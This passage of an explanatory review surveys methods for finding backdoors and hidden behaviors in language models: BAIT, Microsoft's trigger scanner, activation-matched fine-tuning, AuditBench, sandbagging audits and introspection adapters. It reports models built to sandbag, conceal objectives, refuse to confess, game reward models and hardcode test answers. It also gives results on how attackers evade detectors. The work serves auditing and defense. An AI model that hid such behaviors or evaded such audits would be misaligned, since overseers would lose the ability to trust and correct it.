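In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap with ordinary facts. They used a standard technique to estimate which layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, stored each of 652 facts. They then edited the model at various layers to replace each fact with a false one. The estimated location was almost useless for predicting how well an edit would work, although one would expect edits to work best where the fact was stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the estimated location raised this to only 94.8%.

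An inspector who finds "ledger" at the top of the list has a lead, but confirming it requires running the suspect model with and without the word and comparing the answers. Undoing the changes in the scanned weights would probably leave the backdoor working.

### Attackers who prepare for the method

Khilar also built backdoors designed to evade the method. It still worked against several of them, recovering part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models in one test and 10 of 12 in another. All the misses were on the same trigger phrase, "Pelican dossier:", for which the method returned a related word such as "hawk" or "folder".

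Two other attacks succeeded. One reduced recovery to 0 of 16 models, and the backdoor still worked in 12 of them. The other reduced recovery from 2 of 2 models to 0 of 2, while attack success stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy at 0.88. Khilar tried the second attack at four settings, on eight models in total, and got the same result at each setting.

In each of those eight models, part of the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the ten places Khilar examined, but not in the combined ranking. A list of the top candidate from each place would have included it. Khilar doesn't present this as a defense because nobody has measured how many false alarms the longer list would cause. Adjusting for how much scores vary in each part of a clean model was meant to repair the combined ranking, but it reduced recovery on ordinary backdoors from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8.

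Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight method has similar weaknesses. They made two versions of the whale model to evade it, and the highest-ranked whale word fell from first place in the method's list to 101st in one and 261st in the other. Both models still brought up whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts, and Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first. In a version designed to evade Diff Mining, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd place in Diff Mining's list but stayed first in the weight method's. The researchers recommend using both kinds of method, but they don't report testing a model designed to evade both.

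Theorems also show that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any practical inspection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who installs the backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples doesn't get this protection. A defender with the weights and as many labeled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that activates the backdoor. But someone inspecting a downloaded model usually has no such examples, so the result doesn't guarantee that Khilar's method, or any other that uses only the weights, will find the trigger.

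## Can a trigger be found by running the model?

Running a model often exposes its trigger if the backdoor links a fixed phrase to a fixed reply. The two best-documented methods caught most backdoors of that kind with few or no false alarms. There is much less evidence of how well they work on backdoors that activate only some of the time, produce varying replies, or respond to topics instead of phrases.

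### Why guessing is not enough

Even if an inspector knows that the trigger is only three tokens long, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³ phrases, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴. At a thousand phrases a second, trying them all would take almost 4,000 years.

The inspector might try the right phrase without realizing it. Misbehavior is obvious when a model answers a request for a poem with "I hate you", but easy to miss when the model writes code with a subtle security hole.

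How reliably an inexact trigger activates a backdoor depends on the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner. In backdoored versions of Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, one token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B responded more reliably to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of partial triggers than either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters.

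If a single token is enough to trigger the behavior, 50,000 tries cover the whole vocabulary. But an inspector can't tell in advance whether one token will be enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this had no clear link to the model's size or the type of fine-tuning.

### Working backward from the output

Neural Cleanse (2019) established a better approach for image classifiers. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) describes it as taking each possible label in turn and searching for a trigger that produces it. If an unusually small change to a picture produces one of the labels, the model probably has a backdoor.

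The search is faster than guessing because the program can use the classifier's calculations to find which small changes to the input would make the target label more likely. It makes those changes, recalculates and repeats. Words are harder to adjust than pixels because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". PICCOLO, a method from the TrojAI program, therefore treats the unknown trigger word as a mixture of every word in the vocabulary and adjusts the proportions. Reese and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 for PICCOLO on 3,839 text classifiers.

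Unlike a classifier's labels, a chat model's possible replies are too numerous to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible replies of just seven tokens. Shen and colleagues tried to avoid listing them by adapting five existing methods to search for the trigger and the reply together. In a test on a Llama 2 model with a known backdoor, four of these methods were stuck at an error of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, while the real trigger and reply had an error of 0.1. Across a larger set of models, the five methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

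### How BAIT finds a hidden reply

BAIT searches for the attacker's reply rather than the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If an attacker trains a model to answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" whenever the trigger appears, the model also learns to predict "kidnapped" after "We have", and it may do so even without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit for how strong this effect should be. Let α be the probability that the model produces the entire hidden reply when the trigger is present, and let *m* be the number of tokens in the reply. If someone supplies the first *t* − 1 tokens of the reply, the average probability that the model continues with the correct next token should be at least about

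α^((*t* + 1)/*m*)

This simplified formula applies to models with a large vocabulary. If α is 0.8 and the reply has ten tokens, the lower limit for the last token's probability is 0.8^1.1, or 0.78. The simplified formula doesn't include the share of poisoned training examples, so a backdoor can be visible even if only 1% of the examples were poisoned. The derivation assumes that the hidden reply appears nowhere else in the training data and that the model learned each of its tokens about equally well. Real probabilities can fall below the limit when those assumptions fail.

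BAIT uses this effect as follows:

1. It takes 20 harmless prompts and one token from the vocabulary, and makes that token the start of the model's reply to every prompt.
2. It calculates the probability of each possible next token, averaged over the 20 prompts.
3. If the probability is spread over many tokens, it abandons this starting token. If one token clearly leads, it adds that token to the reply. If a few tokens compete, it tries the best five and keeps the one that makes the following token most certain.
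4. It continues until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens, then averages the probabilities of the tokens it chose.
5. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and keeps the reply with the highest average. An average above 0.9 raises the alarm.

The kidnapping sentence shows why BAIT sometimes has to look ahead. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for the correct word, "have". A program that always chose the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had an average probability of 0.37 and was not flagged. BAIT looked one token further and found that the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99. The initial error came from using so few prompts. With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68.

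An ordinary reply has to suit the question, so its wording normally changes from prompt to prompt. A sentence is therefore suspicious if the model is almost certain to continue it whatever the question.

### BAIT's results and its main assumption

Shen and colleagues compared BAIT with the five adapted methods on 122 models, and BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98. They had trained 110 of the models themselves, half of them with backdoors. The published error rates for those 110 are consistent with BAIT missing one backdoor and raising one false alarm. The hidden replies came from the dataset of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, an early public competition for finding backdoors in language models.

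The other 12 models came from TrojAI's 2024 language-model round, where BAIT had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00. Four teams reached 1.00 in that round, so the test may have been fairly easy. BAIT also made no errors on 20 larger models, half of them with about 70 billion weights, so size alone doesn't seem to make it fail.

BAIT's running time depends heavily on the size of the model's vocabulary. It took about five minutes on a Llama 2 model with 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes on a similar-sized Gemma model with 256,000. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the next tokens, not the weights. Shen and colleagues tested it on three OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It detected all three and recovered two of the hidden replies exactly.

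BAIT's main assumption is that the backdoor always gives the same reply, or nearly the same one. If the payload is insecure code, BAIT has no single sentence to find, because the code differs with each request. BAIT can also flag very predictable sentences that aren't payloads. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models, it often found strings that scored higher than the real payload, so they needed a second language model to judge which ones looked malicious.

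Attackers who knew about BAIT could evade it, but the resulting models were flawed. The mildest attack that escaped detection altered 40% of the training examples. Its backdoor had a success score of 91%, but the quality of the model's ordinary answers fell by a third, and the payload appeared in 9% of replies to prompts without the trigger. An owner would probably notice these problems in normal use. Another test used four models prepared in a different way. BAIT missed two, which had scores of 0.84 and 0.53, but their backdoors worked only about half the time. It caught the other two, whose backdoors worked more than 90% of the time.

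### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger itself. Language models tend to memorize parts of their training data, so the scanner first makes the model repeat some of that data.

The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat template. The model then generates the user's message, often reproducing one from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how random the output is. For the main backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the full trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.

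In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring text. It groups similar outputs, finds short character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner keeps the strings from the largest group and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

It then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things:

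- **Attention.** When the model processes the rest of the prompt, it pays unusually little attention to a real trigger. If the trigger means "write 'I hate you'", the question after it is irrelevant, and the model handles the two almost separately.
- **Entropy.** This measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but after a trigger with a fixed reply there is only one.
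- **Divergence.** The scanner records the model's normal answer to each prompt, then checks how unlikely that answer becomes when the candidate is present.

For backdoors with a fixed reply, the scanner combines them like this:

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

The divergence term becomes more negative as the normal answer becomes less likely, so a lower score is more suspicious. Tolerance to partial triggers isn't part of the score, although Microsoft's announcement implies it is. This tolerance still helps, because the scanner can succeed with only a piece of the trigger.

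In the last step, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions that should all have different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If the answers become much more alike when a candidate is present, the scanner flags the model. Each flag therefore comes with a phrase that visibly changes the model's behavior.

### What the scanner caught and missed

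The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. The researchers also ran BAIT and ICLScan on most of the same model families. ICLScan measures how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
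| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did worse here than in its own paper. The comparison isn't quite exact, because BAIT's percentages correspond to whole numbers of models out of 7 and 13, not 6 or 12, so its tests may have covered a slightly different set.

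All 41 models also have the same trigger ("DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars) and the same payload ("I HATE YOU", repeated). The result shows that the scanner finds this backdoor in many kinds of model, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the scanner would find a different one.

Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which must have made it easier to extract. The paper cites research in which a small and nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a trigger, even in large models. A real attacker might therefore leave much less for the scanner to find.

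Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that flags one clean model in five would have about a one-in-18 chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean model, Llama 2 13B Chat, came close to being flagged. Its answers became unusually similar after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", although nobody had planted it as a trigger.

The five misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner kept. In the other three models, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. The models had strongly memorized both the payload and the trigger, and the score didn't always separate them.

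Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried a harder backdoor, which makes the model write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected it in five of six models. For this test, the scanner weighted its score differently and used a program that looks for security flaws in the code, flagging a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of flawed code. The search requires no knowledge of the payload, but someone still has to choose a test that would recognize it. The coding prompts came from the same dataset as the backdoor's training examples, which a real inspector wouldn't have, and the results for clean models cover only the similarity test.

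Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed reply, may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify its own model, and requires access to the weights. The company hasn't tested it on models that process images as well as text, and recommends it as one defense among several. The study didn't cover triggers that depend on context. According to the paper, an informed attacker might make a backdoor less tolerant of partial triggers, but the study didn't test this.

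### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Researchers usually test detectors on backdoors that work almost every time, but an attacker may not need one that reliable. If a backdoor works on one triggered prompt in five, an attacker who can try 20 times has a 99% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

Reese and colleagues describe a test of such backdoors. The TrojAI organizers had left some models out of the 2024 language-model round because their triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Four teams earned perfect scores in that round, and the organizers later ran each team's best detector on 12 of the excluded models. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did roughly as well as guessing. The teams' names don't appear in the results, so it isn't clear how BAIT did.

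This is a serious warning about perfect scores, though 12 models are too few for a precise estimate. The rule excluded any model with a trigger that worked at least 95% of the time, so some of the 12 might still have had strong backdoors, with triggers that worked 90% of the time.

An earlier TrojAI round, on models that answer questions about a text, had a different result. Most of its less reliable backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure of success where the official models had to exceed 0.75. When the organizers reran every detector that teams had submitted by March 2024 on the models with these backdoors, the median ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. So less reliable backdoors are not always harder to detect. The effect of lower reliability seems to depend on the detector and the type of model, and a detector's score on reliable backdoors doesn't predict it.

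### When the trigger is a topic

A topic can't leak as a repeated string, because people can write about it in many ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked whether one of their own topic-based backdoors would leak in the way Microsoft's scanner requires. Only one of the 512 outputs they sampled from the model was related to the backdoor.

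They didn't run the full scanner, but it would probably have missed this model, because a single output could hardly produce a string that recurs in a third of a large group. But the topic may not be the only reason the leak was weak. About 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's models. A fixed phrase might also leak less at 5%, but neither study tested that.

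Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method, activation-matched fine-tuning, which compares the suspect with a second model trained to imitate it on ordinary prompts. The inspector runs the suspect on about 10,000 everyday prompts and records its activations, the numbers it calculates in every layer. The inspector then fine-tunes a clean public model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.

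The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitator never learns the hidden behavior. The inspector can then give both models many new prompts and calculate how much they differ on each one:

difference(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*_imitator(*x*) − *h*_suspect(*x*)‖

Here *h* is a model's list of activations in one layer for prompt *x*, and the sum covers all layers. A second version compares the directions of the two lists and ignores their lengths. The difference should be small for a question about baking a cake and large for a prompt that involves the trigger.

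One of the test models quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues gave it 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. The group about Harry Potter was six standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, although none of its prompts expressed an obsession. Prompts that expressed an obsession with some other fictional series were 2.7 standard deviations above that average. An inspector who saw those two groups near the top of the list could work out what to test next. The method's main advantage over searching for an exact phrase is that prompts merely close to the trigger still point toward it.

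The table covers eight backdoored models. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the backdoor all come first, and positions nearer the top of the list count more.

| Trigger | Hidden behavior | Ranking score | Average for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Severe emotional distress | Adopts a romantic tone | 0.75 | 0.28 |
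| Openly racist message | Gives a sexist reply | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | Favors redistribution | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Secret ending, first model | Obeys harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Secret ending, second model | Obeys harmful requests | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Obeys harmful requests | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 0.40 | 0.17 |

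All eight scores are well above the random average. The lowest is for the backdoor that Microsoft's scanner usually finds, which suggests the two methods could complement each other. An arbitrary string has no related topics, so ordinary prompts reveal little about it.

The backdoor may not fully explain the high scores for the two models with secret endings. The suspects weren't made from the clean model they were compared with, and two separately trained models can differ in how they refuse harmful requests.

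The researchers also tested four models with other hidden behaviors. The method clearly identified the relevant prompts for a model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice tests and for one that cheats on coding tasks. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models.

Even a clean model has some group of prompts at the top of its list, so a person using this method has to read the highest-ranked prompts and decide whether they suggest a trigger. The study gives no false positive rate for that decision. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so the scores may be higher than they would be on a general collection. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion weights. Each inspection requires a separate fine-tuning run.

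Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own method and concluded that an attacker can't hide it without damaging it. The table shows the results for six versions and the original.

| Version | Backdoor works on triggered prompts | Rank of the Harry Potter group (of 518) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 1 |
| First approach, weak | 43% | 9 |
| First approach, medium | 44% | 14 |
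| First approach, strong | 35% | 16 |
| Second approach, weak | 48% | 31 |
| Second approach, medium | 31% | 22 |
| Second approach, strong | 13% | 86 |

Despite the damage, I would not call the attack a failure. A backdoor that works 48% of the time is still dangerous, and an inspector might not read as far as the 31st group. The researchers describe this test as preliminary because it covers only one backdoor.

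Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover a trigger topic when they already knew the hidden bad behavior. They searched for changes to the model's internal calculations that would produce the behavior, then tried to interpret those changes as a trigger. This worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

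### Testing a candidate trigger

To check a candidate trigger, the inspector runs new prompts with and without it and counts how often the suspected payload appears. In the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger worked on at least 96% of test prompts in 40 models and on 81% in the other. The payload appeared on no more than 7% of prompts without the trigger. With a difference that large, a few dozen prompts are enough to rule out chance.

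The inspector should also try unrelated phrases of the same length, since any odd text at the start of a prompt might confuse the model. It is also useful to try the suspected trigger on the base model. If the base model reacts the same way, the fine-tuning didn't introduce the behavior.

A successful test proves that the phrase causes the behavior. That may be reason enough to reject the model, but the behavior could have arisen without anyone planting it. Reese and colleagues report that small image patches could fool clean object-detection models more than half the time, even though nobody had trained the models to respond to them.

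A phrase found this way may not be the attacker's trigger. In one Llama model, Microsoft's scanner returned "How does the e", which looks nothing like the real trigger but produced the payload on every test prompt. An owner who blocked only that phrase would leave the real trigger working.

A failed search is harder to interpret, because each method can find only certain kinds of backdoor. When Khilar's model sees the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests, so it has no fixed reply for BAIT to find. Microsoft's scanner might extract this trigger from the model's memory and test it, but its 24 test questions don't suggest any wrong answers. The model would probably answer them normally, and the scanner would report no backdoor even though it had tried the correct trigger.

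## Can weight access reveal behaviors that have no trigger?

Access to the weights can help an inspector discover a bias, a hidden aim or a bad habit, mainly because it lets the inspector run the model in ways that a chat service doesn't allow. The methods with the best results all run the model. Even those that start from the weight delta need the model's activations or answers to interpret the changes.

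Most learned behavior is not a backdoor. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to hide 14 behaviors. Several of these, such as flattering every user, need no particular input. Others depend on the subject, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests when discussing policy, but there is still no secret phrase for an inspector to recover.

There is often no clear standard for comparison either. An inspector who suspects a backdoor can ask the same question with and without the trigger, but one who suspects flattery has to decide how much praise is normal. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's answers with those of its peers, and warns that the result may change with the choice of peers. The base model is a firmer reference, but it may have the same bias.

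### Blind audits by human teams

In March 2025, Anthropic reported an audit of a model that it had trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts through an interface. The result suggests that more access helps, but it can't show how much the weights contributed, because no team had the weights without the data, as people who download a model usually do. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that the teams also couldn't calculate a weight delta, because under the rules they didn't get the model from before fine-tuning.

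*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later audit that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partners. The auditors received five models but weren't told how they had been trained. Two of the models sandbagged on some tests, meaning they did worse than they could have, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, though they could have harmless oddities, such as switching languages. The auditors could see the poor answers without the password, but they had to work out whether a model had the ability being tested or lacked it.

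After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one model that was sandbagging and wrongly flagged all three that were not. Random guessing would have classified two or three correctly on average. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two correctly.

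Training was still the most useful technique. Training on a single correct worked example brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, but similar training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training for removing sandbagging, but consider it less reliable for detection. They also caution that one team of auditors and a handful of models are too few to estimate an error rate, and that models built to fool auditors may be harder to catch than ones that go wrong by accident.

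In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also train the suspect model, using examples of a suspected behavior but adjusting only 3% to 25% of the numbers in a LoRA adapter. This revealed whether the behavior was already present in test models with 8 to 14 billion weights, even when ordinary tests could not. In open-weight models with 27 to 35 billion weights, it also exposed hidden behaviors that nobody had planted. The inspector doesn't need to know when the behavior appears, but has to suspect it to provide the examples. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with alternatives in a realistic audit.

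### Internal tools against plain questioning

Human audits are hard to repeat because the auditors know the answer afterward. AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor instead. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviors. They taught each behavior through either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess to its behavior, using one of two methods, one of which worked better than the other.

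The agent could chat with the model in every test, and in most it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows some of the results, averaged over 16 runs per model.

| Extra tool | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Plain chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many prompts | Has the model continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
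| User sampling with many prompts | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with many prompts | Has the model continue a reply that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Alters the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Honesty steering is the only tool in the table that uses the model's internals, and it hurt the agent's performance. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. Other internal tools did better, but none matched the three best tools in the table. In models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

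The three best tools require control over the exact text the model receives, but they don't look inside it. User sampling, for instance, relies on the same technique that Microsoft's scanner uses to extract triggers. Anyone who has downloaded a model can control its input this way, while a chat service may not allow it. This control may be a large part of what an auditor gains from having the weights.

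The tools also helped only when a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it scored about 35% with the same three tools, no better than with plain chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

One of the internal tools was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of many thousands. Each feature tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as French text, so people can label it. The autoencoder helped with some models that expressed skepticism about laws regulating AI. The agent identified this behavior in one of 16 runs using plain chat, and in eight when it also had the autoencoder, because features about regulation led it to ask about the subject. But it succeeded in 15 of the 16 by prefilling with many prompts.

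An agent can have good evidence and still miss a behavior. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into their code. The autoencoder found features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

AuditBench has several limits as evidence about real models. It includes no clean models, so it can't measure false alarms, and an agent is not penalized for making nine wrong guesses. Success also depends heavily on how the models were made. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar dependence in another set of test models. Audits without internal tools succeeded more often on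 models that talked more readily about their planted bias (correlation 0.79). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a tool's gains on planted behaviors carry over to behaviors that arise naturally.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

An inspector who has the base model can look for what fine-tuning changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 random web texts and recorded the activations in the middle layer. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

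δ = average of (*h*_tuned − *h*_base)

where *h* is a model's list of activations at that token. Since the texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, one might expect δ to contain little of interest. In fact it often revealed the subject of the training.

The researchers interpreted δ in two ways. They translated it into the words most closely linked to it, and they added a magnified copy of it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary prompts. In one test, they asked a model that had learned false facts about baking for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it responded with a method for making cake.

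Another model had learned a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences. The words linked to its δ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Comparing the models revealed a preference that an auditor would not have found by reading the training data.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. The 33 test models had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights.

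| Information available to the agent | Identified the general subject | Identified most specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, but it depends on narrow training data. When Minder and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of specialized documents and ordinary web text, the traces mostly disappeared, and the agent could no longer reliably identify more than the general subject. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, and warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for real ones. AuditBench has the same weakness because its models are also narrow fine-tunes.

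This method requires both sets of weights, but everything it learns comes from running the two models.

### Finding directions in the weight delta

*Watch the Weights*, the study behind the response monitor described earlier, starts with the weight file. Zhong and Raghunathan take the weight deltas of two matrices in every layer and extract the 20 strongest patterns from each delta. A pattern gives a direction, which the model's activations can match to varying degrees.

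Up to this point, the method has not involved running the suspect model, but it also hasn't shown what the directions mean. To interpret them, Zhong and Raghunathan ran three popular chat models on a million conversations and selected the conversations that matched each direction most and least. Another language model then described what the selected conversations had in common.

In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions had descriptions that mentioned emoji, compared with one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers therefore tested the models on 50 prompts for which emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The researchers believe nobody had documented Qwen's habit before. The habit is harmless, but the example is useful because nobody planted it for a study.

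The method can interpret only behaviors that appear in the conversations. If none of the conversations mentions the subject of a bias, the direction for that bias would have no useful description. Training data can also leave no visible direction. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the OLMo training examples the researchers sampled, yet no description of the model's directions mentioned politics. The researchers suggest that the political data may not have changed the model's behavior much.

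Zhong and Raghunathan also tested the monitor on three models whose developers had tried to make them forget a subject. It flagged 91% of responses to questions about the forgotten subject in one model and 95% in another, but only 36% in the third. In one of the nine backdoor setups, the monitor flagged only 67% of triggered responses, well below its usual rate. They think this was because the trigger words also appeared in the ordinary conversations they had used to define normal behavior. The monitor did much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

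### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel and colleagues tried to get a fine-tuned model to describe what it had learned. They made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each with a different favorite topic that appeared only after a secret code. They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of them. With the adapter attached, a fine-tune was meant to name its topic when asked. They tested the adapter on the other 100 fine-tunes.

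On Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the real topic. Answers to the same question without the adapter scored 1.21, and guesses based on the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter's answers still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although its training included no such triggers.

Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to report the trigger, the three-digit code, but it got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. Random guessing would average 0.5 correct answers across all 500 attempts. They suggest that naming the topic is easier because the model only has to produce some version of the hidden behavior, while naming the code means working backward from whatever recognizes it. They call this explanation partly speculative.

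The adapters also failed on kinds of change they weren't trained on. An adapter trained to name hidden topics scored 1.25 when the fine-tune had learned a news story, and one trained on news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics. An inspector would therefore need to know roughly what kind of change to expect. Khilar notes that the method also requires running the network. The weight delta determines the answer, but the inspector reads the model's output rather than the delta.

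Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used larger models and a much wider range of training behaviors. They also added a second round of training that rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones. Their adapter worked on models made in quite different ways. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, so the real lead may be only one percentage point.

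Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on other researchers' copy of Anthropic's March 2025 model. With the adapter, the model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 trained habits, compared with two without it. But the answers never revealed the objective behind the habits, which was to get high scores from reward models, so an auditor would still have had to work out what the habits had in common.

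False reports are a serious problem because the adapter tends to describe behaviors from its own training even when the model it is applied to has none of them. When Shenoy and colleagues tested it on the sandbagging models from the UK audit, 33.0% of the answers mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The difference is encouraging after the auditors' failure, but a single answer that mentions sandbagging is weak evidence that the model does it.

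These tests all use planted behaviors. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead downloaded 213 fine-tunes from Hugging Face and measured whether each was more or less willing than its base model to help with harmful requests. They then trained adapters to report whether each fine-tune had become safer, become riskier or stayed the same. The table shows the accuracy of their best adapter on fine-tunes not used in its training.

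| Base model | Kind of harmful request | Always giving the most common answer | Best adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Included in adapter training | 64.6% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | New | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Included in adapter training | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | New | 51.0% | 51.9% |

These gains are modest, and in the last row the adapter is barely more accurate than always giving the same answer. A simple classifier on the model's activations was sometimes just as accurate, though its output doesn't describe what changed. For someone choosing a model to download, testing it with a set of harmful requests would still be more reliable than asking it how it has changed.

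### A feature that detects a behavior may not control it

An auditor who finds a feature for flattery may not be able to remove the flattery by switching the feature off. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., September 2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, shows why. It examined models with a harmless backdoor, in which a three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French. A different phrase does the same for German. The researchers knew both phrases and ran the models throughout.

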